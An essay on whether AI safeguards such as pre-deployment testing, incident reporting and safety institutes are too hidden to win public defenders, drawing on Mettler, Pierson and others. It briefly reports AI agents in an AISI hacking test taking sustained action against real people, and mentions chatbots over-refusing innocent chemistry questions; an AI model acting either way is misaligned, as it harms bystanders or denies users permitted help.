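# Invisible governance: whether AI safeguards are too hidden to win public defenders

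## What the submerged state is and how it applies to AI safeguards

The American political scientist Suzanne Mettler uses the term "submerged state" for government benefits that reach people so indirectly, through the tax code or private firms, that recipients do not see the government's role. In *The Submerged State* (2011), a book about welfare policy in the United States, she argues that citizens cannot judge or defend a programme they do not notice, which leaves the debate to the interest groups that do notice it.

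Since 2023 several governments have built safeguards around advanced artificial intelligence. Some test new models for dangerous abilities, some require companies to report serious incidents, and some have set up institutes to do the technical work. Few of these safeguards involve ordinary people directly, so they may share the weakness that Mettler found in hidden welfare programmes. People who do not see a safeguard may do nothing when a government or a company tries to weaken it.

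### The homeowner who never used a government programme

Since 1913, US federal tax law has let homeowners subtract mortgage interest from their income before they work out their tax. A household that itemises (lists its deductions one by one instead of taking a flat standard amount) and pays 24 per cent on its top slice of income can cut its tax bill by as much as $4,800 if it has $20,000 of interest. It gets this benefit by filling in a line on a form, without receiving a cheque or hearing from an official. The Congressional Research Service (2026), in *Reforms to the Mortgage Interest Deduction with Revenue Estimates*, put the cost at $52.6 billion in 2025 across 17.8 million tax returns, or roughly $3,000 a return, with more than three quarters of the money going to people with incomes of $200,000 or more.

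That homeowner may well deny ever having used a government social programme. In a 2008 survey, about 60 per cent of people who had claimed the deduction said they had never used one, against 27 per cent of people who had lived in government-subsidised housing (Mettler and Koch 2012, *Who Says They Have Ever Used A Government Social Program?*). Some of the denials probably come from the phrase itself, which to many Americans means welfare. In *Invisibility and Policy Design*, Mettler attributes the gap between the two groups to how people receive the help, and rejects the view that Americans are simply ignorant. People easily recognise a programme as government's when they have to deal with officials often to get it, but they miss government's part when the help comes through a tax form or an employer's health plan.

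Mettler's contrasting case is Sam Marchesi, who left school after eighth grade, fought in the Pacific, and trained as a carpenter under the G.I. Bill, which paid for veterans' education after the Second World War. "Thank God the government had the doors open for us," he told her half a century later. In *20,000 leagues under the state*, she finds it hard to imagine her own students saying the same of the tax-favoured savings accounts that helped pay for their degrees.

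The mortgage deduction is a tax expenditure, a benefit that a government gives by charging less tax instead of paying money out. US law has required the budget to list tax expenditures since 1974. The Treasury Department's *Tax Expenditures Fiscal Year 2027* gives the statutory definition as revenue lost through "a special exclusion, exemption, or deduction from gross income", or through a special credit, a lower rate or deferred tax. "Special" implies a comparison with a normal tax system, which the 1974 Act did not define, so what belongs on the list is partly a matter of judgement. A deduction that cuts a household's tax bill by $4,800 has the same effect on the government's budget as a cheque for $4,800. But the deduction is harder to notice because, as the Tax Policy Center remarks in *Tax expenditures*, nobody can see revenue that a government never collected.

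Political scientists care about this because of policy feedback, in which a policy changes later politics by giving people resources, interests or beliefs that lead them to defend or attack it. Someone who lives on a public pension has a reason to vote against anyone who would cut it. Mettler and Koch, following the political scientist Paul Pierson, say that a mass public reacts this way only if people notice some outcome in their lives and can trace it to something government did. The homeowner may well notice the smaller tax bill but does not think of it as help from the state.

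A regulatory backstop is a rule or guarantee that works in the background and is noticed mainly when it fails. Deposit insurance is the standard example. Because the government has promised to repay depositors if a bank collapses, they have little reason to withdraw their money at the first rumour of trouble, so a run that could have sunk the bank never starts.

AI safeguards are more like deposit insurance than a tax break, which makes it harder for them to win public defenders than for the policies Mettler studied, since her homeowner at least gets money from the tax break. Joe Soss and Sanford Schram, political scientists whose scheme Mettler and Koch borrow, distinguish how visible a policy is from how close it comes to people's daily lives. Hidden welfare benefits are hard to see but close to daily life. AI model testing is both hard to see and distant, and the scheme predicts little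 public response of any kind to such policies.

### Testing, reporting and institutes

Pre-deployment testing is the examination of an AI model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before its developer releases it. Testers may check whether a model can break into a mock company network, or ask it chemistry questions whose answers would be as useful for making poisons as for making drugs. Developers test their own models. In Britain the AI Security Institute (AISI), founded by the government in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, also tests them, but only with the companies' consent. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that two leading developers might stop sharing theirs. The US Center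 for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) works under similar voluntary agreements. A presidential order of June 2026 added a classified scheme for measuring models' hacking abilities. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency sets the scheme's standard and decides which models meet it, and the government then asks developers for up to 30 days of early access. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and empowers the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to run its own evaluations.

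Ordinary people see only a little of this. British results sometimes make the news abroad. In December 2026 The Jakarta Post reported AISI's finding that two OpenAI models had beaten a simulated company network that took five months to build, one of them in just over five hours (*OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). Other findings appear in system cards, the long technical documents that developers publish alongside a model. Less is public in the United States. The June order does not publicly define the models it covers, and when the White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August, it withheld the document, the measures and the start date, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

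Some of the secrecy has a sound technical reason. An executive at Scale AI, which built a 600-question chemistry test with CAISI, explained in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models learn tests that circulate widely, so a good test is one they have not seen. The questions therefore have to stay hidden, but that reason does not apply to the results.

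Incident reporting means telling an authority when an AI system causes, or nearly causes, serious harm, so that the authority can warn others and look for patterns. It can be a legal duty or a voluntary practice. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Britain has no comparable general duty. So far, the public has mostly seen voluntary disclosures. In 2026, AI companies published accounts of their own models' part in cyberattacks, and in August the AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in one of its own hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how staff paused the riskiest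 tests, tightened the agents' internet access and then resumed most of the work. People who follow such stories in the news learn what an organisation chose to publish, but seldom whether any law required it to tell anyone.

A safety institute is a government body of technical staff who study advanced AI, test it and advise the rest of the state. AISI is a directorate of Britain's science ministry and has no regulatory role. Ten other countries have set up something similar, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. CAISI sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the standards agency of the US Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in 2026 it took the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, with the initials CAISSI. This report uses the more familiar CAISI. The Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI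 safety*, put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The EU's AI Office does some of an institute's work but also enforces the law. AISI publishes its research on its website. CAISI stopped publishing its assessments of models in June 2026, which the Associated Press contrasted with the practice of the US road safety agency, which crash-tests cars and publishes the results.

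### Unseen existence, unseen source, unseen benefit

A safeguard can be invisible in three ways, and each would need a different remedy.

With unseen existence, people do not know that a measure is there. The Obama administration, for example, delivered its 2009 tax cut by taking slightly less out of each pay packet, and in one poll only 12 per cent of voters knew that their taxes had fallen. President Bush's 2001 tax cut, by contrast, came with a cheque and a letter announcing it, according to *Mark Schmitt Reviews Suzanne Mettler's "The Submerged State"*. With unseen source, people know they have something but not that government is behind it, as in the homeowner's case. With unseen benefit, people cannot see the harm that a safeguard prevented, such as a bank run that never began. A letter from the president can fix the first problem and a government label the second, but neither would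 show people an attack that never happened.

| Safeguard | Unseen existence | Unseen source | Unseen benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | In part: British results reach the news, while much of the US scheme is classified | Yes: users meet a company's product, and the findings sit in the company's own documents | Yes |
| Incident reporting | Largely: filings pass between companies and officials | Often: a disclosure looks like the company's own candour, whether or not a law lies behind it | In part: a report shows harm that happened, never the repeat that it averted |
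| Safety institute | Probably, for most people | No: the institutes are openly government bodies | Yes |

AI safeguards come closest to Mettler's original idea in the column on source, because a private firm stands between the citizen and the state. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, noted that recent system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. Few users are likely to read far enough to learn that British officials helped make an American product safer.

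Unseen benefits are a harder problem for AI safeguards than for welfare. The cost of the mortgage deduction is known to the nearest hundred million dollars, but nobody has a comparable figure for the attacks or accidents that testing has prevented. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, but that count doesn't measure the harm avoided. From the outside, an institute that prevents a great deal looks much like one that prevents nothing. Public indifference to an AI safeguard may therefore be a reasonable response to thin evidence, though Mettler would not describe homeowners' indifference to the mortgage deduction that way.

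### A chain of four links

The worry about AI safeguards amounts to a chain:

1. People do not see the safeguard.
2. So they feel no loyalty to it.
3. So few of them defend it.
4. So it is easy to weaken.

A defender here is a person or group that acts to keep a safeguard when it is threatened, which takes more than approving of it in a poll. The steps of the argument are worth testing separately because each sounds natural after the one before, yet any one can fail while the others hold.

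Surveys and checks of what each agency publishes can show whether people see a safeguard. Visibility may differ by country and by audience. An institute whose results appear in a Jakarta newspaper is at least partly visible, even if most British voters could not name it.

To test whether knowing about a programme makes people support it, researchers tell some people about it, leave others uninformed and compare their opinions. People may want somebody to test AI models without having heard of any body that does, and they may like a programme less once they see it clearly. In one of Mettler's experiments, people who learned how unevenly the mortgage deduction's benefits are distributed turned against it, according to Ursula Hackett's review for the University of Oxford's politics blog. In Mettler's later work, as described in The American Prospect, Americans' use of government programmes and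 their anger at government rose together.

A policy can be defended without public loyalty, as the homeowner's case shows. Most people who claim the mortgage deduction give government no credit for it, yet it has lasted for more than a century. Congress capped the size of the eligible loan in 1987 and lowered the cap in 2017, but kept the deduction. Mettler, in *Why Americans Can't See Government*, explains that the groups that gain most from hidden benefits know exactly what they gain, give money to politicians of both parties and lobby far from public view. An organised constituency like this, with a concentrated stake in a policy and the means to lobby for it, can sustain the policy without public affection. The evidence for such support is in election results, lobbying records and who spoke up in fights over the policy. It is far from obvious who would defend AI testing in this way. The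 companies with the most at stake are the ones whose products the testers examine, though they are not simply opponents. By August 2026, OpenAI was asking policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

Testing whether a lack of defenders makes a safeguard easy to weaken requires comparing institutions' budgets, staff, legal powers and publications before and after a change of government. A safeguard can also lose ground for reasons that have nothing to do with the public. AISI and CAISI both lack the power to compel a company, and both work on a subject remote from most voters' lives. Yet in July 2026 Transformer estimated that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. It also reported that the White House had removed CAISI's new director after four days, partly, by some accounts, out of dislike for Anthropic, where he had worked. A quarrel between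 the administration and the company would explain the removal without Mettler's theory. To support the claim that a lack of defenders makes safeguards easy to weaken, there would have to be evidence that officials met little resistance when they weakened a safeguard, and that where they did meet resistance, it changed what they did.

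## The theory that visible policies create their own defenders

The idea that a policy can create its own supporters is older than the term "policy feedback". In 1935 the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote, in a book about tariffs, that "new policies create a new politics". Most of his colleagues continued to treat policy as a product of politics, and research on how policy shapes politics did not pick up until the 1980s. Pierson (1993) organized that research in *When Effect Becomes Cause*. The claim that people will not defend AI safeguards they cannot see depends largely on the mechanisms he described.

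### How a policy changes the people around it

Pierson separates what people get from a policy from what they learn from it. He calls the results resource effects and interpretive effects.

Pensions for Union veterans of the American Civil War are a standard example of a resource effect. *Policy Feedback*, a 2022 survey of the field by Béland, Campbell and Weaver, describes the case using the work of the sociologist Theda Skocpol. As Congress made the pensions more generous, more veterans joined the Grand Army of the Republic, their largest organisation. This growth made its leaders care more about pensions, and they set up a committee in Washington to lobby Congress and the pension office. Later, party politicians used the pensions as patronage, which reduced support for the scheme and helped to delay a general system of old-age pensions until the New Deal of the 1930s.

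A policy can also give a group the means to organise. Swedish law put trade unions in charge of unemployment funds, so workers had a practical reason to join a union. Pierson cites comparative research that found union membership rose quickly and settled at a higher level in countries where unions ran these funds.

Interpretive effects arise because nobody has time to work out everything a government does. People rely on cues, and the design of a policy affects which cues they get. Pierson's example is NASA, which chose a crewed space shuttle over uncrewed alternatives and so drew far more public attention to each flight. NASA's supporters hoped the attention would bring political support, but the loss of the shuttle Challenger gravely damaged the agency's reputation.

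The indirect delivery that Mettler describes preserves the resource effect but removes most of the interpretive effect. Homeowners have a reason to defend the mortgage interest deduction, but many do not know that it is a government programme.

Pierson did not claim to have proved much of this. He thought particular effects were easy to illustrate, but wrote that nobody yet knew how common feedback on interest groups was. He suspected, though, that effects on the mass public might turn out to be the most important political consequence of the growth of government.

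### What a voter would have to notice

R. Douglas Arnold's *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), a book about how members of the US Congress decide how to vote, gives the clearest conditions for an interpretive effect. As Pierson summarises them, voters must first experience an outcome distinct enough to make them ask what caused it. They must then be able to trace the outcome to a government action, and that action to a politician they can reward or punish, a requirement Arnold calls traceability.

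A policy can do a great deal of good and still fail these conditions, because they depend on its design. People are more likely to notice a benefit that goes to a concentrated group all at once than one spread thinly and intermittently across everyone. They are also more likely to notice a policy's effects if they are in touch with one another, as dairy farmers are but disabled people who lose part of their payments generally are not. Every extra step between a law and its outcome makes it harder to trace the outcome to the law. Manufacturers can see what a tariff does to their profits, while shoppers who dislike a price rarely blame trade policy for it. Pierson adds that politicians would ideally like a policy's benefits to have short causal chains and its costs to have long ones. In a later review of research on the mass public, Campbell also includes the size of the benefit and how officials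 administer it.

The table applies Arnold's conditions to four policies.

| Policy | Does a voter notice an outcome? | Can the voter trace it to government? | Can the voter trace it to a politician? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly Social Security payment | Yes | Yes | Weakly for the payment, easily for a cut |
| Mortgage interest deduction | Barely | Seldom | Hardly ever |
| Deposit insurance | Only when a bank fails | Yes, once the government repays depositors | Seldom |
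| Pre-deployment test that leads a developer to fix a model | No | No | No |

Social Security, the US public pension, comes closest to meeting all the conditions. A federal agency sends the money every month, so the chain from policy to benefit has one step. Pensioners have less reason to credit particular politicians, because Congress created the programme in 1935 and the payment now rises with prices by formula. Pierson, drawing on Kent Weaver's work, points out that such indexing hides the decision makers. But members of Congress would have to vote for a cut, and pensioners would see the result in their bank accounts.

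The mortgage deduction fails at an early step in the theory, even though it lowers a homeowner's tax bill directly. A homeowner could notice the saving only by comparing the bill with the larger one they would otherwise have received, and few people have reason to do that. Those who do would trace the benefit to a 1913 law passed by legislators who are long dead.

Deposit insurance normally produces no outcome for people to notice. When a bank fails and the government repays its customers, the benefit and its source are obvious, but voters may still be unable to tell which politician was responsible. Pierson's example is the collapse of many American savings and loan institutions, lenders that specialised in home loans. The government had insured their deposits, so much of the cost fell on the Treasury. He writes that the rules' legislative history was so tangled that "even the most incensed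 taxpayer" could hardly know whom to hold accountable.

The AI test meets none of the conditions. Suppose testers at Britain's AISI discover that a new model, when prompted in a certain way, will help an intruder break into a hospital's network. They tell the developer, which fixes the fault before release. An intruder who would have used the model gets no useful help from it, and the hospital runs normally. To reward anyone for this, a patient would have to notice that nothing had gone wrong, connect that to a change in a piece of software, connect the change to a test, and connect the test to the ministers who founded the institute. The company made the fix and can describe it to the public as its own work. Arnold's disabled claimants at least know they have lost money, but the patients have no way of knowing that anyone protected them.

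The test also lacks the protection that Social Security gets because people would notice a cut. If a government ended the testing, no one's payment would shrink the following month. Voters would certainly notice if an attack eventually succeeded, but to blame the government they would need to know that the test had existed and would probably have caught the fault.

Arnold's theory is widely used, but its central claim about causal chains has had little empirical attention, according to the preprint *The effect of policy traceability on legislative incentives*. Some of the best evidence on voters comes from Hamel's *Traceability and Mass Policy Feedback Effects*, which compares two American job schemes of the 1930s. The Works Progress Administration hired and paid workers itself, while the Public Works Administration subsidised jobs with private employers. The first increased support for the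 Democrats, who had created both, but the second had no discernible effect on voting. People in both schemes got work, so the result suggests that putting a private firm between the government and the public, as AI testing does, can be enough to stop the government getting credit.

### Visible but distant

Joe Soss and Sanford Schram's work on American welfare reform gives a reason to doubt that publicity alone would win AI safeguards public defenders. In the 1990s, some Democrats believed that if cash welfare for poor families came with a duty to work, the public would think better of the recipients and become more generous. Congress passed such a reform in 1996. Soss and Schram tested this belief against opinion data in *A Public Transformed* (2007). They present the results more briefly in *Welfare reform as a failed political strategy* (2006), which compares opinion before 1992 with opinion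 after 1997 and leaves out the years of heated campaigning in between.

Most of the expected change did not happen. Americans were as likely as before to blame poverty on lack of effort, and opposition to raising the living standards of the poor increased. The share of people who named welfare among the country's most important problems fell from 26.6 per cent in 1996 to 4.8 per cent by 2000. In 2001, half of those asked whether welfare had changed significantly over the previous five years said no or did not know.

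Soss and Schram's explanation is that welfare was highly visible but distant from most people's lives. Few Americans received it, so most could not check what they heard against experience and relied on politicians, the media and their existing beliefs. In a 1994 poll, most people thought the main cash programme was one of the two largest items in the federal budget, though even at its peak it cost less than 5 per cent as much as Social Security. They argue that people value such a policy mainly for what it affirms about their society and rarely notice changes to its design.

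A publicity campaign would probably make AI model testing more visible but leave it distant from people's lives. People might then feel strongly about testing without knowing what the testers do, and a government could drop the demanding tests while keeping the testing institute and its press releases. The comparison with welfare is imperfect because many people use AI products, and a test result for a product they use could feel closer than a rule about somebody else's benefits. Soss and Schram also note that the same policy can be close to one group and distant from another. Model testing, for example, is already close to the people who defend computer networks for a living.

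### Why hidden benefits survive

In Mettler's account, the submerged state is notoriously hard to reform, even though few citizens are loyal to its unseen policies, because the industries that profit from it defend it. "Groups double down and they protect the existing system," she said of past attempts at change, in The Cornell Daily Sun's *Affordable Care Act Provisions That Went Beyond Healthcare Unseen by the Public* (2018). Salon's *Obama's forgotten triumphs* (2011), an extract from her book, compares Obama's task with that of early twentieth-century reformers, who had to break up or rebuild entrenched relationships before they could change anything.

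Obama's record shows how strong those relationships were. According to Ursula Hackett's review for the University of Oxford politics blog, Mettler credits him with eliminating hidden policies only in student lending, where the government stopped subsidising banks to make loans and lent the money itself, saving $43 billion. His health reform passed with much cooperation from the affected industries, and it rearranged the hidden subsidies without abolishing them.

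Pierson offers another reason why tax breaks last, one that does not depend on lobbying. Legislators review ordinary spending every year but not tax breaks, so no regular event puts tax breaks on the agenda. The mortgage deduction continues if Congress does nothing. An agency funded by annual appropriations, such as CAISI in the United States, needs someone to propose its funding and vote for it each time. Obscurity therefore helps the tax break in a way that it may not help the agency.

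Other programmes have lasted without an attentive public. Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes, serves people with little political weight, and Béland and colleagues attribute its resilience to powerful allies, including state governors. During the Second World War, when Social Security did not yet have many pensioners to defend it, its own officials protected it from cuts. By contrast, the cash welfare programme that Congress ended in 1996 was among the most visible US government programmes. Its recipients were poor and politically weak, and its visibility made it a target for opponents.

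So an unseen policy is fragile mainly when it also lacks an organised group to defend it. For AI safeguards, how many people have heard of them matters less than who would lose something definite if they disappeared.

Regulation tends to organise its opponents before its defenders. Pierson cites David Vogel's study of American business in the early 1970s, when Congress passed rules that applied across many industries. Executives who had seen themselves as steelmakers or grocers discovered a common interest, and they founded or revived groups such as the Business Roundtable and the US Chamber of Commerce. AI testing has a similar imbalance, since any burden falls on a handful of wealthy developers while the benefit is spread across everyone. AISI and CAISI have probably faced less hostility from developers because they lack legal powers.

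### Who would fight for AI testing

Organisations paid to test models, such as Scale AI, which built a chemistry test with CAISI, have a direct interest in testing. But a voluntary scheme that officials run largely in-house gives outside evaluators little income to defend. A law that made every developer pay for an independent test would do for evaluators roughly what the unemployment funds did for Swedish unions. It would also carry the risk that undid the Civil War pensions, because evaluators would have reason to defend any test that brought in fees, whether or not it found any problems.

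Insurers are less obvious candidates to defend AI testing. A company that insures businesses against losses from AI needs to know which models are more likely to lead to a claim, and a good government test would help it set prices, but only if it can see the results. Since CAISI no longer publishes its assessments, an insurer would lose little if the American tests ended. AISI's published results are more useful to insurers and might in time give them a reason to defend its tests.

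Developers have the largest stake in testing, and they have reasons both to support and to oppose it. Testing can delay a release or expose an embarrassing fault, but a clean result may reassure customers, and cooperating with a voluntary scheme may help to hold off a stricter law. OpenAI, for instance, has asked for more support for CAISI but might reportedly withhold new models from AISI. Pierson warns that when a programme depends on something a group controls, such as information or skilled staff, the group gains influence over the programme. Because AISI depends on developers for access to models, developers' support is likely to be firmest for testing that they can still refuse.

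Security agencies look like the strongest defenders. They have permanent staff and large budgets, and they can lobby ministers or a president in private. The American order of June 2026 already gives the National Security Agency a central role in judging models' hacking abilities. An agency that finds early access to new models useful will want to keep it and will not need public support to do so. But it has much less reason to fight for tests of whether a model gives dangerous medical advice, or for publishing any results, and its preference for secrecy could leave the public with even less to see.

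The institutes' own staff might play the part that Social Security's officials played in the 1940s. CAISI is badly placed to do this because it has a small budget and recently lost its director. AISI has more money, and outsiders can cite its published research to argue for keeping it. Neither has anything like the millions of claimants who eventually supported Social Security.

Few groups in this list would defend everything a safety institute does. The likely targets of an attack, such as banks, hospitals and power companies, might be a more promising constituency. They already pay for their own computer security, each has a lot to lose, and they know how to lobby. But they would have to be convinced that government tests reduce their risk, and that is hard to argue to a finance director without a figure for attacks prevented.

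### What makes a reform last

A reform can help to create organised support that did not exist before it. In *Reforms at Risk*, Patashnik (2008) examines why some celebrated American reforms endure after Congress enacts them and others do not. He stresses that the political struggle continues after enactment, and argues that reforms last when they reorganise the interests and institutions around them. A reform's popularity when it is enacted then matters less than whether, some years later, companies and officials have arranged their affairs around the new rules.

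Pierson's idea of lock-in explains one way this can happen. People make commitments in response to a policy, and these make the policy harder to abandon. Social Security pays today's pensioners out of today's contributions. A switch to private savings would require current workers to pay for their parents' retirement and their own at the same time, which is why Pierson thinks President Reagan could not seriously attempt one. Britain had no mature earnings-related pension, so Margaret Thatcher's government could move a large part of retirement provision into private hands. Lock-in can work even if the public does not like the policy and no lobby defends it. Pierson observes that it often takes an issue out of politics, because once-realistic alternatives no longer seem possible.

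Little of this has happened around AI testing. If the British government ended AISI's tests, developers could release their next models on schedule or slightly earlier, and probably few other organisations would have to change anything. But if hospitals and government departments bought only models that had passed a test, or if insurers wrote test results into their policies, ending the tests would disrupt contracts. The people who held those contracts would object, even if most voters had still never heard of AISI.

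Clever design cannot guarantee that a policy will win lasting support. In 2013 Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, examined President Obama's health reform and the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened financial regulation after the crisis of 2008. Both were law, but opponents were still fighting to keep them from becoming established. Patashnik and Zelizer argue that scholars had paid too little attention to how fragile inherited commitments are, and that a reform's capacity to change politics is "contingent, conditional, and contested". Pierson had conceded twenty years earlier that feedback rarely works in isolation from a country's institutions and party system. The same kind of AI institute could therefore become established under one government and lose its funding under another.

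Of the two Obama reforms, Dodd-Frank is more like AI testing. Millions of people can point to an insurance policy they got through the health reform, but the main benefit of financial regulation is a crisis that does not happen, and its costs fall on banks that are well equipped to complain.

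## The argument that safeguards last longer when few people notice them

If a rule burdens a few well-organised firms and nobody can see its benefits, publicity may bring it more opponents than supporters. Some people who want AI safeguards to last therefore recommend writing the rules while few people are paying attention and avoiding a public fight for as long as possible, which is roughly the opposite of what Mettler's work would suggest.

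### When a visible policy makes enemies

After studying why some reforms last, Patashnik turned in *Countermobilization* (2023) to policies that provoke a counterattack. He argued that a counterattack requires a motive, the means and an opportunity at the same time. On the podcast Trending Globally, he said people are more likely to have a motive when a policy imposes costs on a region or an organised group, seems to reward the undeserving, or threatens values and institutions they are attached to. The means are the money and organisation to keep a fight going. American politics offers many opportunities because a group that fails to persuade one set of policymakers can try another.

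Safety rules can provoke anger too. In the early 1970s, US regulators required new cars to have a device that prevented them from starting until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress barred the regulators from requiring it. The nearest AI equivalent is probably a chatbot that refuses to answer a student's innocent chemistry question because the developer made its filters too broad. The student now blames the company, but she might blame the government instead if it advertised its part in making chatbots safer. Showing people the source of a safeguard can therefore bring blame as well as credit.

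Patashnik also studied cases where a backlash might have been expected but did not come, including the government rescue of the savings and loan institutions. According to Pierson, voters could not work out whom to blame for the collapse of those institutions. Taxpayers had reason to be angry, but the tangled history may have protected the politicians responsible.

But obscurity does not hide AI testing from the people most likely to attack it. Patashnik's *Limiting Policy Backlash* (2019) sets out eight strategies for avoiding backlash, including relying more on taxes that people barely notice, which hides a programme's cost from those who pay for it. The companies that submit models for testing bear most of its cost, and they know about it whether or not the public does.

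In a review of *Countermobilization*, SoRelle (2025) thinks Patashnik defines backlash so broadly that it includes ordinary lobbying by groups that stand to lose money. She suggests keeping the word for people who feel they are losing status. By her definition, developers' lobbying against a testing rule is not backlash, and it would go on in private even if no voter had heard of the rule. Publicity adds the danger that testing could become identified with one party, and people with nothing material at stake might oppose it because of who supports it. SoRelle's clearest example is the campaign in North Carolina against legal protections for transgender people, which placed no direct burden on those who opposed them.

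Patashnik's evidence that backlash has become more common since the 1970s comes from episodes he collected from The New York Times for 1960 to 2019. This count can show that people often attack policies they notice, but it cannot show that unnoticed policies survive, because newspapers are unlikely to cover a programme that officials drop quietly.

### Who wins when voters look away

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the Oxford political scientist Pepper Culpepper studies the rules on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against the wishes of its managers. These rules matter a great deal to workers, who can lose their jobs after a takeover, yet the public rarely pays attention to them. Culpepper finds that parties and legislatures mostly stay away from the subject and that organised managers get to make the rules. Managers owe this influence less to campaign donations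 than to skilful lobbying and to legislators who defer to them. The closing chapter concludes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up", where salience is the weight that the public and politicians give an issue at a given time.

Public attention to an issue can change suddenly. *Quiet politics* (2011), a blog post about the book, gives the example of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal. Conflicts of interest at accounting firms had been a dull technical matter. Once they became a public issue, the accounting industry's usual methods of influence largely stopped working.

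AI model testing seems well suited to quiet politics because it is technical, few voters follow it, and officials need the companies' own engineers to explain the products. If Culpepper is right, rules settled quietly in this field will tend to be ones that developers can accept. Britain's voluntary arrangement is at least consistent with that. Such a safeguard might last for decades because it requires so little of anyone powerful, so its survival would be poor evidence that it had much effect.

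Culpepper's work also offers some encouragement to people who want to defend safeguards quietly. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021) discusses research on Denmark, where strong trade unions make deals away from publicity using much the same methods as employers. Anyone with access and expertise can use these methods, which in AI could include the staff of a safety institute or a security agency.

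Louder politics could also hurt those people. Culpepper argues that populist politicians weaken business when they reject experts, because deference to expertise is one of the main advantages business has in private negotiations. He cites the British minister Michael Gove, who said during the Brexit campaign that the country had "had enough of experts". The same attitude would hurt AISI more than a large company, which would still have its money and products, because AISI depends on other people trusting its staff's expertise.

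Public attention doesn't reliably favour the stricter rule either. Swiss business associations lost national votes on executive pay and immigration despite being united. But they beat a proposed inheritance tax by presenting it as a killer of small and medium-sized firms, a phrase the press took up. AI companies could similarly argue that a testing law would crush start-ups. Culpepper thinks the side with less money can win when its cause gets media coverage, but only on the few issues that the public has time for.

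### Writing the rules before the public arrives

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who writes about the politics of AI, thinks campaigners should be much more careful about seeking that coverage. Leicht (2026), in *Seductive Salience*, claims that once some aspect of AI becomes a big political issue, policy on it becomes volatile and detached from the merits. AI's effects spread through complicated systems, so people struggle to tell what AI has caused and fall back on simple stories. Voters who have heard that AI takes jobs will blame it for the next rise in unemployment, whatever the real cause.

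Politicians add to the problem by fitting AI into fights they are already having. Leicht's example is Bernie Sanders, the left-wing US senator, who campaigned against corporate power for decades before he took up AI safety. Leicht considers the bill by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez so incoherent that even sympathisers defend it only as a way to send a message. He expects its success to depend on what Americans think of democratic socialism.

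Leicht accepts that some policies need public pressure. Large-scale redistribution to workers who lose their jobs could never pass without it, he says, and a roughly right version would still do some good. But a roughly right version of rules for the most capable models may be worse than none. Heavy-handed rules could lead companies to use their best models only inside their own laboratories, where outsiders have less influence over them. Legislators in a hurry might also write a short-lived technical detail into law. A statute that named a particular hacking test, for instance, would keep developers working on that test long after every new model could pass it.

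He therefore wants experts in industry and on the pro-regulation side to compromise early, and to spend some of their political money on persuading politicians to leave the subject alone for now. He accepts that this would only delay them, perhaps not for long. He published the essay in April 2026. That summer he told Jordan Schneider, in ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, that AI was already getting far more news coverage. He thought many politicians would avoid the subject until after the congressional elections in November and then enter 2027 convinced that they had to act.

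Some support for Leicht comes from a study that recommends the opposite strategy. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) advises campaigners to organise people around everyday harms, which should raise the salience of AI and create demand for rules that also reduce the larger risks. According to its abstract, messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise the 1,063 people tested, and messages about human extinction had the least in every demographic group. But a parent who joins a campaign because she fears for her child may have no opinion on whether anyone checks a model's hacking ability, and politicians could satisfy her with a law on children's chatbots that leaves testing unchanged. The message tests measure what moves people, and it would take a study of actual legislation to find out whether demand for one kind of rule carries over to another.

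Leicht grants that public attention to an issue helps people stop things. A very mixed coalition helped to defeat proposals in Congress to block state AI laws, and its members needed to agree on little except that they disliked the proposals. He means this as a limited concession, but most of what defenders of safeguards do is stop things. To save a testing institute from closure, for example, a large group of supporters with vague and slightly confused views may be enough.

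### Quiet advocacy can produce a visible safeguard

Leicht's advice concerns how rules get written, as does most of what Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a co-founder of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), says about working out of sight. In *The invisible side of AI governance*, Segerie (2026) estimates that 70 per cent of CeSIA's work consists of private memos and letters to a single policymaker, and guesses that perhaps 90 per cent of policy work inside administrations is invisible. In France, where the president's office and a few ministries decide most AI policy, he would rather brief the two or three officials who matter than the whole parliament.

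Segerie lists decisions shaped by people hardly anyone could name, who set AISI's agenda, got provisions on general-purpose models into the EU's AI Act, and negotiated the Seoul commitments that led most leading developers to publish safety frameworks. He adds that CeSIA was not in the room for the vast majority of these decisions, and he partly accepts a colleague's objection that press attention may have given people access in the first place. His list is good evidence that a lot of quiet work goes on, but much weaker evidence that this work, rather than the surrounding publicity, produced the results.

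Even if Segerie is right about the causes, we can't infer from them how visible a safeguard should be once it exists. One of CeSIA's own successes was privately helping to add questions to the G7's Hiroshima Process questionnaire on AI safety for leading developers. The questions cover whistleblower protection and when a risk becomes unreasonable, and the companies' answers are meant to be published. Segerie also counts the EU AI Office's whistleblower channel among insiders' achievements, and that channel would be useless if employees of AI companies had never heard of it.

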